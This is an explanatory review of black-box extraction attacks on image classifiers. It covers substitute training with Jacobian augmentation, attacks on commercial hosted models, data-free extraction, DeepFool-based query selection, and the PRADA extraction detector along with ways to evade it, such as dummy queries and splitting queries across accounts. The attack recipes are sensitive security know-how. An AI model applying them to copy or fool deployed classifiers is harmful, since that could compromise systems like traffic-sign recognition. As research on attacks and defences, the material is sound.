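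Evaluations that need an accurate distance now tend to combine attacks. No single attack in *AttackBench* matched the best-known perturbation on every image, and Cinà and colleagues suggest that combining several would give more reliable results. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. Its rankings were the same across three evaluation tiers, labelled 4k, 8k and 12k, in six of eight combinations of norm and dataset. DeepFool remains useful when an approximate distance is enough and the attacker or evaluator has to process many images with little compute.

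## How does an attacker build a substitute for a model it can only query?

DeepFool needs gradients. An attacker who can only query the victim can train a substitute on the victim's answers and compute gradients on that. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used substitutes to attack models hosted by three companies. Their attacker starts with about a hundred example images, sees only the label the victim returns for each query, and knows nothing about the victim's design or training data.

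### Jacobian-based augmentation

The main difficulty is choosing the queries. The attacker cannot send every possible input, since even images of 784 purely black or white pixels come in 2^784 versions. Random noise does not work either. Papernot and colleagues tried it, and the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise is so unlike the images that the victim classifies. Their method therefore starts from a few realistic images and grows the training set from them:

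1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task. For images this is usually a convolutional network, whose layers scan the image with small filters.
3. Query the victim for the label of every new input.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
5. Make one new input from each input in the set, add the new inputs to the set, and go back to step 3.

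Step 5 uses the Jacobian of the substitute F, the matrix of derivatives of each output probability with respect to each input component. If the victim gives an input x the label c, the attacker takes the Jacobian's row for c, keeps only the signs, and moves every component by a fixed amount λ:

$$x_{new} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[c]\big)$$

Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1. For the small classifier of 3s and 7s, the row for "7" has the same signs as the weights w, so the attacker copies each image that the victim labels a 7 and makes every pixel 0.1 brighter or darker. The substitute's output changes fastest in these directions, and the victim's labels for the copies show whether its output changes there too. The aim is to reproduce the victim's decision boundary with few queries, and the substitute's accuracy is secondary.

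With a positive λ, this formula moves the image to where the substitute is more confident in the victim's label. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues reimplemented the attack and, in *PRADA* (2018), describe the step as a fast gradient sign step, which would move the image the opposite way, towards the boundary. Papernot and colleagues refined the method to cover both directions by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. Against a neural network trained on MNIST, this raised the share of test images on which substitute and victim agreed from 78% to 89% after nine rounds. Papernot and colleagues suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the permitted range, where clipping makes them less useful.

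Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and, after six rounds, 6,400. Every input costs one query, and after ten rounds the total is 102,400. To limit this, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling, a way of picking κ items at random from a list of any length. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker extends only κ randomly chosen inputs per round. Starting from n images, ρ rounds then cost

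$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho-\sigma)$$

queries instead of n·2^ρ. With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds need 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries. In the MNIST experiment, sampling reduced the agreement from 89% to 83%, which was still better than the 78% of the unrefined method.

### Attacks on hosted models

MetaMind was an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and after 36 hours the service returned a classifier with a reported accuracy of 94.97%. They could query it for labels but could not see its architecture or training method. They then attacked it using two starting sets: 150 images from the MNIST test set and 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

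After six rounds, the first substitute classified 81.20% of the test images correctly and the second 67.00%. Papernot and colleagues used each substitute to perturb the 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second, so the hand-drawn digits worked nearly as well as images from the victim's own dataset.

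These rates count every perturbed image, including those that the victim would have misclassified anyway. The victim's accuracy is about 95%, so such errors can explain only about 5 percentage points of each rate.

The size of the perturbation matters more. A change of 0.3 leaves the digits readable, but it is nearly a third of the brightness range and about three times the root-mean-square size of the lengthened perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues used. Against a victim that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the transfer rate rose from about 22% for a change of 0.25 to 76% for 0.4 and 85% for 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker could erase the digit by turning every pixel the same mid-grey.

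The success of a large perturbation depends on more than its size. Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack on their own digit classifiers with a change of about 0.25. Adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method transferred 24% of the time, close to the earlier 22%, while random perturbations with the same limit fooled the victim only 7.5% of the time.

For a harder task, Papernot and colleagues trained a victim on German traffic signs in 43 classes. They built two substitutes from 1,000 starting images and one from 500. By the doubling rule, six rounds take 64,000 queries when starting from 1,000 images and 32,000 when starting from 500. With a change of 0.3, the victim misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the perturbed images. This 0.3 is on a different scale from the one in the digit experiments, because they had centred the traffic-sign images and divided them by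 their standard deviation.

They also had Amazon and Google train classifiers on MNIST, which were about 92% accurate. They started from 100 images, used either a neural network or logistic regression as the substitute, and again changed each pixel by 0.3. The table gives the share of all perturbed images that the victim misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
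|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with sign reversal and sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, which helps to explain the high rates. Goodfellow and colleagues had already driven a linear classifier's error to 99% with a smaller change, and here the substitute could be the same type of model as the victim. Papernot and colleagues could not find out what Google used. The experiments were properly blind, since the researchers did not know how the services built their models. However, the victims were digit classifiers that the researchers had commissioned, and they were considerably less accurate than good MNIST models of the time.

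### Do the substitute's architecture and accuracy matter?

Papernot and colleagues concluded that the choice of architecture has a limited effect on transfer. They tested nine substitutes against one victim, each built from 150 images over six rounds, with a change of 0.4:

| Substitutes | Accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| One with the victim's own architecture | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| Five other convolutional networks | 74.67–79.19% | 61.17–65.95% |
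| Three networks without convolutional layers | 68.99–71.25% | 43.48–54.45% |

The conclusion holds within the middle group, where the number and size of the layers made little difference. But removing the convolutional layers lowered transferability by at least 6.7 points compared with the worst of that group, and copying the victim's architecture raised it by about 10 points compared with the best. With larger perturbations the gap narrowed, and all the substitutes except the exact copy levelled off between 72% and 80%.

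Juuti and colleagues found a stronger effect with a change of about 0.25. They built networks of one to five layers and tried each as the substitute for each of the others. The transfer rate was lower than with matching architectures in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, and in 17 it fell by 25% to 85% of its value. The two deepest networks, both convolutional and with nearly the same number of parameters, worked about as well against each other as substitutes with matching architectures. So an attacker does not need to know the victim's exact design, but using the wrong type of network can make the attack much less effective.

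The other conclusion was that a substitute's accuracy does not correlate strongly with transfer. The traffic-sign experiment supports this, as the substitute with 60% accuracy did at least as well as the two with 71%. In the MetaMind attack, substitutes that differed by 14 points in accuracy differed by less than 6 in transfer. Across the nine digit substitutes, however, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is 0.88.

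Most of that correlation comes from differences between the three groups in the table. Among the five convolutional networks that did not copy the victim, the correlation is −0.26, which is too weak to indicate a relationship with only five models. Accuracy may therefore have looked like a good predictor mainly because the networks most similar to the victim were also the most accurate.

### Substitutes and victims of different kinds

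In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, their second paper on the attack, Papernot and colleagues included victim models that are not neural networks. They compared five learning algorithms on MNIST: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines (here linear classifiers with the widest possible margin between classes), decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests on individual pixels), and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the label of the most similar training image).

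Researchers used each algorithm to train five models, each on a separate set of 10,000 images, then tested every model on adversarial examples made for the other four. Every logistic regression model misclassified at least 94% of these examples, and every neural network misclassified at least 49%. Transfer was weaker between models trained with the same algorithm for the other three algorithms.

They then trained one model of each kind on the full training set and tested transfer between algorithms, using a change of 0.25 per pixel for most of the algorithms. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which model they were made for. A majority vote among all five models misclassified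 up to 44.14%. Examples made for the decision tree changed the images only about a tenth as much as the others, so their transfer rates are not comparable with the rest.

Logistic regression was the better source of adversarial examples against every kind of victim except neural networks. It takes little compute to train, and it stopped improving as a substitute after about 1,600 queries.

The victim does not need to have gradients, because augmentation uses only the substitute's. After ten rounds with sign reversal and sampling, neural-network substitutes agreed with four of the five kinds of victim on 77 to 83% of test images. They agreed with the decision tree on only 48%, perhaps because a tree's output changes in jumps. Support vector machines made poor substitutes, agreeing with the neural network and logistic regression victims on about 12% of images, barely more than the 10% expected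 from guessing among ten digits.

### Stronger extraction attacks

Juuti and colleagues improved the attack in two main ways. The original method trains each substitute with a fixed learning rate for a few passes over the data, but they chose both settings by cross-validation, which trains on part of the labelled starting set and tests on the rest. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting.

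The other improvement was in how the queries were generated. When a substitute changes little between rounds, each new input moves in nearly the same directions as the last, so the inputs begin to overlap and their labels add little information. Juuti and colleagues moved each input towards a randomly chosen class in several small steps, covering about a quarter of the pixel range in total instead of a tenth. For traffic signs, they also tried shifting the colour channels at random, without using the substitute.

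They compared these attacks with a 2016 method by Tramèr and colleagues, which starts from random inputs and then searches along lines for points near the victim's decision boundary. Each attack could use a little over 100,000 queries, and all but Tramèr's started from ten natural images per class. Agreement in the table measures how well the substitute reproduces the victim's labels on test images, with every class weighted equally. The transfer rates are for targeted adversarial examples, which are meant to make the victim predict a specific wrong class.

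| Choice of queries | Digits: agreement | Digits: targeted transfer | Traffic signs: agreement | Traffic signs: targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, then line search | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Original Jacobian-based augmentation | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Steps towards random classes, tuned training | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random colour shifts, tuned training | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% |

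On digits, much of the gain came from training. Targeted transfer reached 28.3% with tuned training and the original type of query. The traffic-sign results are further evidence that a faithful copy is not necessarily a good source of adversarial examples. Random colour shifts produced the substitute that agreed best with the victim, but its targeted transfer rate was a third of the rate with steps towards random classes.

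Juuti and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains when the victim returns all its class probabilities instead of only a label. They trained substitutes on natural images only, up to 50 per class. Probabilities improved the substitute's agreement with the victim by no more than 3 points, so hiding them does little to prevent copying. Probabilities had more effect on transfer. With 50 images of each digit, untargeted transfer rose from 48% to 65% and targeted transfer from 16% to 20%. For traffic signs, targeted transfer rose from 25% to 35%, while untargeted transfer was above 90% even with labels alone.

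### Natural images, or no images at all

In those experiments, natural images were far more efficient queries than synthetic ones. A substitute reached 93% agreement with 500 natural digits. The original augmentation method achieved only slightly more with 102,400 mostly synthetic queries and less careful training. Other extraction attacks assume the attacker has a large collection of natural images and selects the most informative ones, for example those closest to the substitute's boundary as measured by DeepFool. Juuti and colleagues point out that successful extractions on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 had relied on victims and substitutes that both started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet. This makes extraction easier because the two models already have much in common.

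An attacker may have no suitable images, for instance if the victim classifies medical scans. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) generates all the queries instead. It starts by sending random noise to the victim and training the substitute to reproduce the probabilities the victim returns. It then uses the improved substitute to generate new inputs, and repeats the two steps.

Yuan and colleagues describe two ways to carry out the second step. One trains a generator network to produce images that the substitute assigns to chosen classes with high confidence, with an extra term in the loss that penalises images for being too similar to each other. The other, which usually worked better, draws a random list of class probabilities y and adjusts a noise image x until the substitute's output matches it:

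$$\min_x\; L_{CE}\big(F(x),\,y\big)$$

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when F(x) equals y. Both versions use the substitute's gradients because the victim's are unavailable. If the substitute starts to resemble the victim, the generated inputs should become more like the victim's training data, which improves the substitute further.

Fixed noise is not enough to train a good copy, as Papernot and colleagues had also found. Yuan and colleagues tested their full method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other sets of small images. They report that it improved the copies' accuracy by 44.57% over extraction with auxiliary datasets, and that the copies helped make adversarial examples for the victim. However, their attacker sees the victim's full probabilities, while Papernot and colleagues allowed only labels.

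### Detecting extraction from the pattern of queries

Papernot and colleagues' attack also succeeded against some victims trained to resist adversarial examples, so a model's owner may prefer to stop the extraction itself. Juuti and colleagues proposed a detector, PRADA, that examines the distances between one client's queries. Distances between ordinary queries tend to follow a normal distribution, while synthetic queries often lie at an artificially regular distance from earlier ones. For example, in Jacobian-based augmentation with λ = 0.1, every new digit is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its source image before clipping.

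For each new query, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest stored query with the same predicted label and adds it to a list. It stores the new query too, unless it is unusually close to one already stored. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

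The d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and lower otherwise. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold that the model's owner chooses.

On digits, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 raised no false alarms. It detected the original augmentation attack after 120 queries, the attack with steps towards random classes after 130, and Tramèr and colleagues' attack after 5,560. The first two attacks began with 100 natural images, so PRADA detected them almost as soon as they started sending synthetic ones.

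Attacks were harder to detect on traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 avoided false alarms but missed the attack with steps towards random classes, because its large steps happened to produce distances similar to those between natural images. A threshold of 0.94 caught this attack after 440 queries, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But that rate excludes the realistic case of a car sending a series of pictures of the same sign as it approaches, which triggered many false alarms at the higher threshold.

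Even if PRADA detects an attack quickly, it may be too late to prevent untargeted transfer. Juuti and colleagues' substitutes for the traffic-sign model reached 91% untargeted transfer with five natural images per class, about 215 queries, before the attacker sent any synthetic queries that PRADA could detect. Some of that transfer may be due to the large perturbation size, about 0.25, but they tested random perturbations only on digits. PRADA is more useful against targeted attacks. At ten images per class, roughly when it raises the alarm, the targeted transfer rate was 17%, compared with 85% eventually.

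An attacker who knows about the detector can try to hide the pattern by adding dummy queries that make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues calculated that attacks would need 3 to 10 times as many extra queries as they originally used. The original digit attack used 1,600 queries and would need 14,274 more. These figures are lower bounds, because they chose the required distances without constructing images to match. Their attempts to construct such images from random noise or perturbed natural images failed or took too long. An attacker can more simply divide the queries among many accounts, as Papernot and colleagues had already suggested. Juuti and colleagues accept that this defeats PRADA if the attacker has enough accounts. PRADA works best where a model runs on a device with a single user.

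### A conditional guarantee of success

None of these attacks guarantees that an example made on the substitute will fool the victim. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) prove such a guarantee under certain assumptions in *Contract And Conquer*, a preprint from March. Their method builds a new substitute for each image it attacks, instead of one for all images.

The attack begins with an image x and a radius δ, the largest change allowed to any pixel. From 10,000 held-out images, the attacker takes the 299 closest to x, queries the victim for their labels, and trains a small substitute network on them and x. The attacker then finds an adversarial example z₁ that fools the substitute and stays within δ of x, and sends it to the victim. If the victim returns the same wrong label as the substitute, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the attacker adds z₁ and the victim's label for it to the training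 set and trains the substitute again.

The next search covers only the part of the original region that lies close to the failed example. After round j, its radius is

$$\rho_j = t\,\|z_j - z_{j-1}\|_\infty$$

where z₀ = x and t is a number below 1, set to 0.99 in the experiments. The search region therefore shrinks by at least the factor t in each round, and after n − 1 rounds its radius is at most tⁿ⁻¹δ.

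The guarantee assumes that the substitute learns the victim's label for every training point with some margin. Its score for that label must exceed every other score by more than 2ε. It also assumes a limit γ on how fast any score can change per unit of l-infinity distance. Over a distance d, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2γd, so the substitute cannot change its label within ε/γ of a training point. Once the search radius falls below this distance, the substitute has no adversarial example left in the region. The last assumption is that the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. These assumptions contradict each other unless an example has transferred by the first round n − 1 for which

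$$t^{\,n-1}\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

If ε/γ were a hundredth of δ (an invented figure), the bound would be about 460 rounds, and each round trains a network.

The guarantee is that either an example transfers within the stated number of rounds or one of the assumptions does not hold. It does not prove that every victim has an adversarial example within the radius. If a victim gives the same label everywhere in the region, no example can transfer, and the attack on the substitute must fail at some point. Chistyakova and Pautov say that the attacker can check the assumptions in practice, and they leave relaxing the assumption about the attack on the substitute to future work.

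In the experiments, the method succeeded on all 100 images tested for each victim. On ImageNet it averaged just under 490 queries per image. When the victim returned only labels, the average largest pixel change was 0.153 for a ResNet-50 network and 0.165 for a vision transformer, a more recent type of image classifier. The averages for GeoDA, the closest competing attack by this measure, were 0.180 and 0.190. When the victim returned probabilities, the method's averages were 0.122 and 0.144. Three of its four averages exceed the stated radius of 0.125, which should not happen if every example stayed within that radius. The experiments show that the method finds fairly small perturbations with few queries, but they do not confirm the guarantee for the radius given in the paper.

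## How does DeepFool help in choosing the queries that train a substitute?

An attacker with a limited number of queries should choose inputs whose labels the substitute can't already predict. DeepFool helps find them by estimating how far an input is from the substitute's decision boundary.

### Why inputs near the boundary are informative

Suppose a victim model takes a single input x between 0 and 1, and returns "7" when x is at least 0.37 and "3" otherwise. The attacker knows only that there is one threshold. After n random queries, the threshold must lie between the highest x that the victim labelled "3" and the lowest that it labelled "7", a gap of about 2/n on average. Narrowing this gap to 0.001 takes about 2,000 queries. Most of them don't narrow it at all, because an attacker who already knows that 0.5 is a "7" learns nothing from a query at 0.9.

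The attacker can instead always query the middle of the gap, which is the best current estimate of the boundary. The victim returns "7" for 0.5, "3" for 0.25 and "7" for 0.375, so after three queries the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Each query halves the gap, and ten are enough to narrow it to 0.001. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) uses a threshold like this to relate model extraction to active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Under certain assumptions about the data, the number of labels needed to train a linear classifier with d inputs to an error rate of ε grows roughly as d/ε with random examples but only as d·log(1/ε) with well-chosen ones.

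This result does not extend to neural networks, whose boundaries bend and may have separate parts. If the victim in the example also returned "3" between 0.8 and 0.9, the attacker would never find out, because every query after the first is below 0.5. Attackers therefore often choose queries that are varied as well as close to the boundary.

### Two uses of DeepFool

In DeepFool active learning, the attacker uses DeepFool only to measure distances and sends the victim unmodified images. In adversarial augmentation, the attacker sends the perturbed images.

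In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) developed the first method to reduce the number of images that people have to label. The method trains a network on the images labelled so far and runs DeepFool on a random pool of unlabelled ones. People then label the images with the shortest perturbations. Ducoffe and Precioso chose DeepFool because it is fast and needs no tuning. The perturbations it finds can be much longer than the shortest possible ones, but this affects which images are chosen only if it changes their order.

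The usual alternative, uncertainty sampling, selects the images for which the network's probabilities are most evenly spread. The two methods can select different images because DeepFool's choice also depends on how fast the logits change as the image changes. An image with a larger gap between its top two logits can be closer to the boundary if that gap closes faster.

Ducoffe and Precioso also add each perturbed copy to the training set with the same label as the original, without asking for a second label. This is reasonable when people provide the labels, since by definition a person would give an adversarial example the same label as the original. An attacker copying a victim cannot assume this, because the victim may misclassify the perturbed copy too. In adversarial augmentation, the attacker therefore also queries the victim for the copy's label. If the victim returns the original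 label, the substitute's boundary is too close to the image in that direction, and retraining can correct it.

Ranking natural images and querying perturbed ones can correct different mistakes. Suppose images have two components that are nearly equal in every natural image. The victim labels an image "7" if the first component exceeds 0.5 and "3" otherwise, while the substitute applies the same rule to the second component. Ranking would select natural images near (0.5, 0.5), which the two models would mostly label the same way. But DeepFool would move the image (0.2, 0.2) to about (0.2, 0.51), which the substitute labels "7" and the victim labels "3". Querying the victim with this perturbed image would expose the substitute's mistake.

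The example also shows that measuring agreement between the two models is not enough to establish that adversarial examples transfer. These models agree on nearly all natural images, but the substitute's minimal perturbations change only the second component, so they never fool the victim.

### Ranking public images

*A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applied DeepFool active learning to model extraction. The attacker has no images from the victim's task and sees only the labels the victim outputs. The queries come from 100,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs, even when the victim classifies digits. The victims were trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and the substitutes had the same architecture as the victims.

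The attacker uses a fifth of the query budget for validation images and a tenth for a random starting set, then divides the rest over ten rounds. With 20,000 queries, this leaves 1,400 per round. After each round, the attacker trains the substitute from scratch and uses it to choose the next images.

Pal and colleagues compared random selection, uncertainty sampling, DeepFool and core-set selection. Core-set selection repeatedly picks the image whose probabilities on the substitute differ most from those of the images already chosen. They also tried a combination in which DeepFool shortlists images close to the boundary and core-set selection picks a varied set from them. They tested five budgets, from 10,000 to 30,000 queries in steps of 5,000. The table shows the substitute's agreement with the victim on the victim's test images, averaged over the five budgets.

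| Selection | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.5% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 78.2% |
| Uncertainty | 96.7% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Core-set | 96.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| DeepFool | 96.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| DeepFool, then core-set | 97.3% | 80.5% | 71.7% | 81.4% |

DeepFool did better than random selection in 18 of the 20 pairings of dataset and query budget, but core-set selection had higher average agreement than DeepFool on three of the four datasets and matched it on MNIST. Using DeepFool and core-set selection together was best in 13 of the 20 pairings. The advantage over random selection was largest on Fashion-MNIST, where 10,000 queries selected this way gave 73.5% agreement and 30,000 random ones gave 71.6%. On CIFAR-10, no selection method added more than a percentage point on average, while tripling the number of random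 queries added 13 points. Small differences may be due to chance, since agreement sometimes fell as the budget grew. With core-set selection on Fashion-MNIST, for example, it fell from 81.2% with 20,000 queries to 79.5% with 25,000.

Other factors mattered more than how the queries were selected. With 100,000 queries, agreement on CIFAR-10 was 81.6% with photographs as queries and 10.6% with random noise. When the victim returned all its probabilities instead of just a label, the best agreement with 10,000 queries rose from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.7% to 86.9% on traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues found a gain of at most 3 points from probabilities, but their attacker queried with images from the victim's own task.

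The 2019 paper measured only agreement. In *ActiveThief* (2020), a later version of the same work, Pal, Gupta and colleagues also measured transfer. They perturbed the victim's test images using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25, and calculated the share of all perturbed images that the victim misclassified. The comparison included Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based augmentation, which starts from images of the victim's task.

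| Queries used to train the substitute | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 40.3% | 82.6% | 84.8% |
| Random public images | 49.8% | 85.8% | 93.4% |
| Core-set | 47.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| DeepFool | 59.6% | 84.3% | 93.8% |
| DeepFool, then core-set | 53.1% | 84.3% | 93.3% |

On MNIST, selecting images with DeepFool gave a clearly higher transfer rate than any other method, although the combined method usually produced better agreement. Core-set selection matched DeepFool's average agreement, but its transfer rate was 12 points lower. On the other two datasets, the choice of public images made almost no difference, and random selection had the highest rate on CIFAR-10. A change of 0.25 is large for a colour photograph, so these perturbations may have been strong enough to fool the victim regardless of which images were used to train the substitute.

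Ranking is also harder to detect than augmentation because the attacker sends only natural images. PRADA detected Jacobian-based augmentation within 210 to 710 queries but did not detect the combined attack even after 30,000.

### Sending the perturbed images

In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, Li, Yi and Zhang (2018) tested adversarial augmentation. They kept Papernot and colleagues' procedure, which starts from 100 images and doubles the set each round, but made the new images with one of six white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a fixed-length step, as Jacobian-based augmentation does. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack instead choose the step length for each image so that the image crosses the substitute's decision boundary.

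They measured agreement and transfer. For transfer, they recorded the victim's accuracy on fast gradient sign examples made with the substitute, so lower accuracy means better transfer. The table shows the results after 25,600 queries.

| Method for making queries | MNIST: agreement | MNIST: victim's accuracy | CIFAR-10: agreement | CIFAR-10: victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 88.2% | 6.5% | 84.1% | 34.1% |
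| DeepFool | 94.2% | 6.3% | 79.7% | 25.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 92.2% | 5.6% | 72.6% | 33.8% |

On MNIST, DeepFool's advantage in transfer came earlier. After 3,200 queries, the victim's accuracy was 8.3% with DeepFool and 14.4% with the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool queries produced better transfer than fast gradient sign queries but worse agreement, so a study that measured only agreement would have ranked the fast gradient sign method higher.

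The CIFAR-10 figures are uncertain because the runs also differed by chance. Before the first round of augmentation, all six substitutes had trained on 100 ordinary images each, so the choice of attack could not yet have affected the results, but the victim's accuracy already ranged from 45.3% for the DeepFool runs to 57.1% for the Carlini and Wagner runs. Chance differences are probably smaller after 25,600 queries, but they could still account for part of DeepFool's 8-point lead over the fast gradient sign method.

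To save queries, Li and colleagues then sent only ten of the new images per round. They chose images about which the substitute was most uncertain (its probabilities were most evenly spread) and which were also far from those already in the training set. With images made by the Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST, they report that this method reduced the victim's accuracy to 10% after 600 queries. Selecting by uncertainty alone took over 1,600 queries, and the original procedure took over 10,000. With DeepFool images on CIFAR-10, they report that selection reduced the number of queries from more than 10,000 to fewer than 1,000.

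The savings may be smaller than this. In the first experiment on MNIST, the victim's accuracy had already fallen to 6.9% after 6,400 queries with unselected Carlini and Wagner images, and to 8.3% after 3,200 with DeepFool images. Compared with these, 600 queries is roughly 80 to 90% fewer. On CIFAR-10, the two experiments are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues report that 400 selected Carlini and Wagner queries reduced the victim's accuracy to 10%, but in the first experiment it was still 33.8% after 25,600 unselected ones. Selection might remove some unhelpful images, but a difference this large suggests that other settings also changed.

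### Query selection compared with data and architecture

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, compared both uses of DeepFool with other factors that affect extraction. They trained three victims on CIFAR-10 and 180 substitutes for each, one for every combination of three architectures, three sources of images, five budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries, and four ways of choosing queries. The victims returned only labels. The main measure was again agreement, which they call fidelity.

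They examined five factors:

- **The victim's accuracy.** With matching architectures and 45,000 of the victim's training images, substitutes reproduced 95 to 98% of the victim's correct labels but only 21 to 51% of its mistakes. More accurate victims were therefore easier to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the victim's accuracy as a limit on agreement, but it is not a strict one, since one substitute reached 91.95% agreement with a victim that was 91.76% accurate.
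- **The substitute's architecture.** With 1,000 training images, a ResNet-18 agreed with the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch on 82.5% of test images, a ResNet-34 on 78.7%, and the smaller SimpleNet on 51.0%. With 45,000, all three were between 91% and 94%. The two ResNet substitutes started from ImageNet weights and SimpleNet did not, so much of its early disadvantage may come from the lack of pre-training.
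- **Pre-training.** SimpleNet was better at copying victims that had also trained from scratch. With 45,000 artificial images, it reached 68% agreement with each of those two victims and 51% with the pre-trained one.
- **The attacker's images.** With 10,000 queries, a ResNet-18 substitute reached 91.0% agreement with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch using CIFAR-10 images, 84.7% using CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same classes, and 73.4% using artificial images.
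- **The choice of queries.** Oliynyk and colleagues compared random selection with active learning (DeepFool followed by core-set selection), DeepFool augmentation, and a combination in which active learning chooses the images to augment.

For the last factor, they give a full comparison for ResNet-18 substitutes trained on artificial images. The table shows the percentage-point change in agreement relative to random selection, averaged over the three victims. Active learning has no entry at 45,000 queries because that budget covers every available image.

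| Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | +0.4 | +0.3 | +4.5 | +2.8 | – |
| DeepFool augmentation | −1.9 | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Both | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

DeepFool augmentation reduced agreement in 9 of the 15 individual comparisons. This is likely because half of the queries in each augmentation round are near-copies of the other half, so the substitute sees fewer different images. Active learning helped most with 10,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that with fewer queries, the first substitute is too poor to rank images well.

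Optimising the queries helped less with real images. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the attacks with optimised queries improved agreement by only 0.4 to 1.7 points over random selection when they could choose among CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10 images. Replacing artificial images with CIFAR-10 images added almost 18 points at 10,000 queries. An attacker who wants a faithful copy should therefore look for better images and a pre-trained substitute before optimising the queries.

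The same advice may not hold for an attacker who wants adversarial examples that transfer. Oliynyk and colleagues measured transfer only as a side question, and the examples they made with DeepFool transferred at rates of 0 to 16%. They suspect that DeepFool's perturbations were too small to fool the victim. If so, we can learn little from these low rates about whether one way of choosing queries produced a better substitute than the other for stronger attacks.

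## Do DeepFool's perturbations carry over from the substitute to the victim?

DeepFool's perturbations usually don't carry over to the victim at their default length. DeepFool stops just past the substitute's decision boundary, and the victim's boundary is often further away or oriented differently. This geometry supports Oliynyk and colleagues' suspicion that the perturbations are too small.

### Two flat boundaries

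Suppose the substitute and the victim are both linear two-class models that give an input x the same label. The substitute's boundary is at a distance d_s from x and the victim's is at a distance d_v. Let n_s and n_v be the unit normals, the vectors of length 1 that point from x straight towards each boundary, and let t be the angle between them. DeepFool moves along n_s. With an overshoot of 1 + e, its perturbation is

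$$r = (1+e)\,d_s\,n_s$$

Only the part of r that points along n_v brings the input closer to the victim's boundary. That part has length (1 + e)d_s cos t, so the perturbation fools the victim only if

$$(1+e)\,d_s\cos t > d_v$$

If t is 90° or more, no overshoot is large enough. Otherwise, the overshoot has to exceed d_v/(d_s cos t).

If d_s = d_v = 1 and the angle is 60°, DeepFool's default step of 1.02 covers only 0.51 of the distance to the victim's boundary (1.02 × 0.5), and the attacker needs a step of length 2 to reach it. At a cosine of 0.1, or about 84°, the attacker needs a step of length 10. The default step crosses the victim's boundary only if the angle is less than about 11°.

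Transfer also depends on the distances to the two boundaries. If the victim's boundary is half as far away as the substitute's, the default step just reaches it at 60°. A victim with several classes has a separate boundary for each wrong label, and an untargeted perturbation needs to cross only one of them. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the condition is only approximate.

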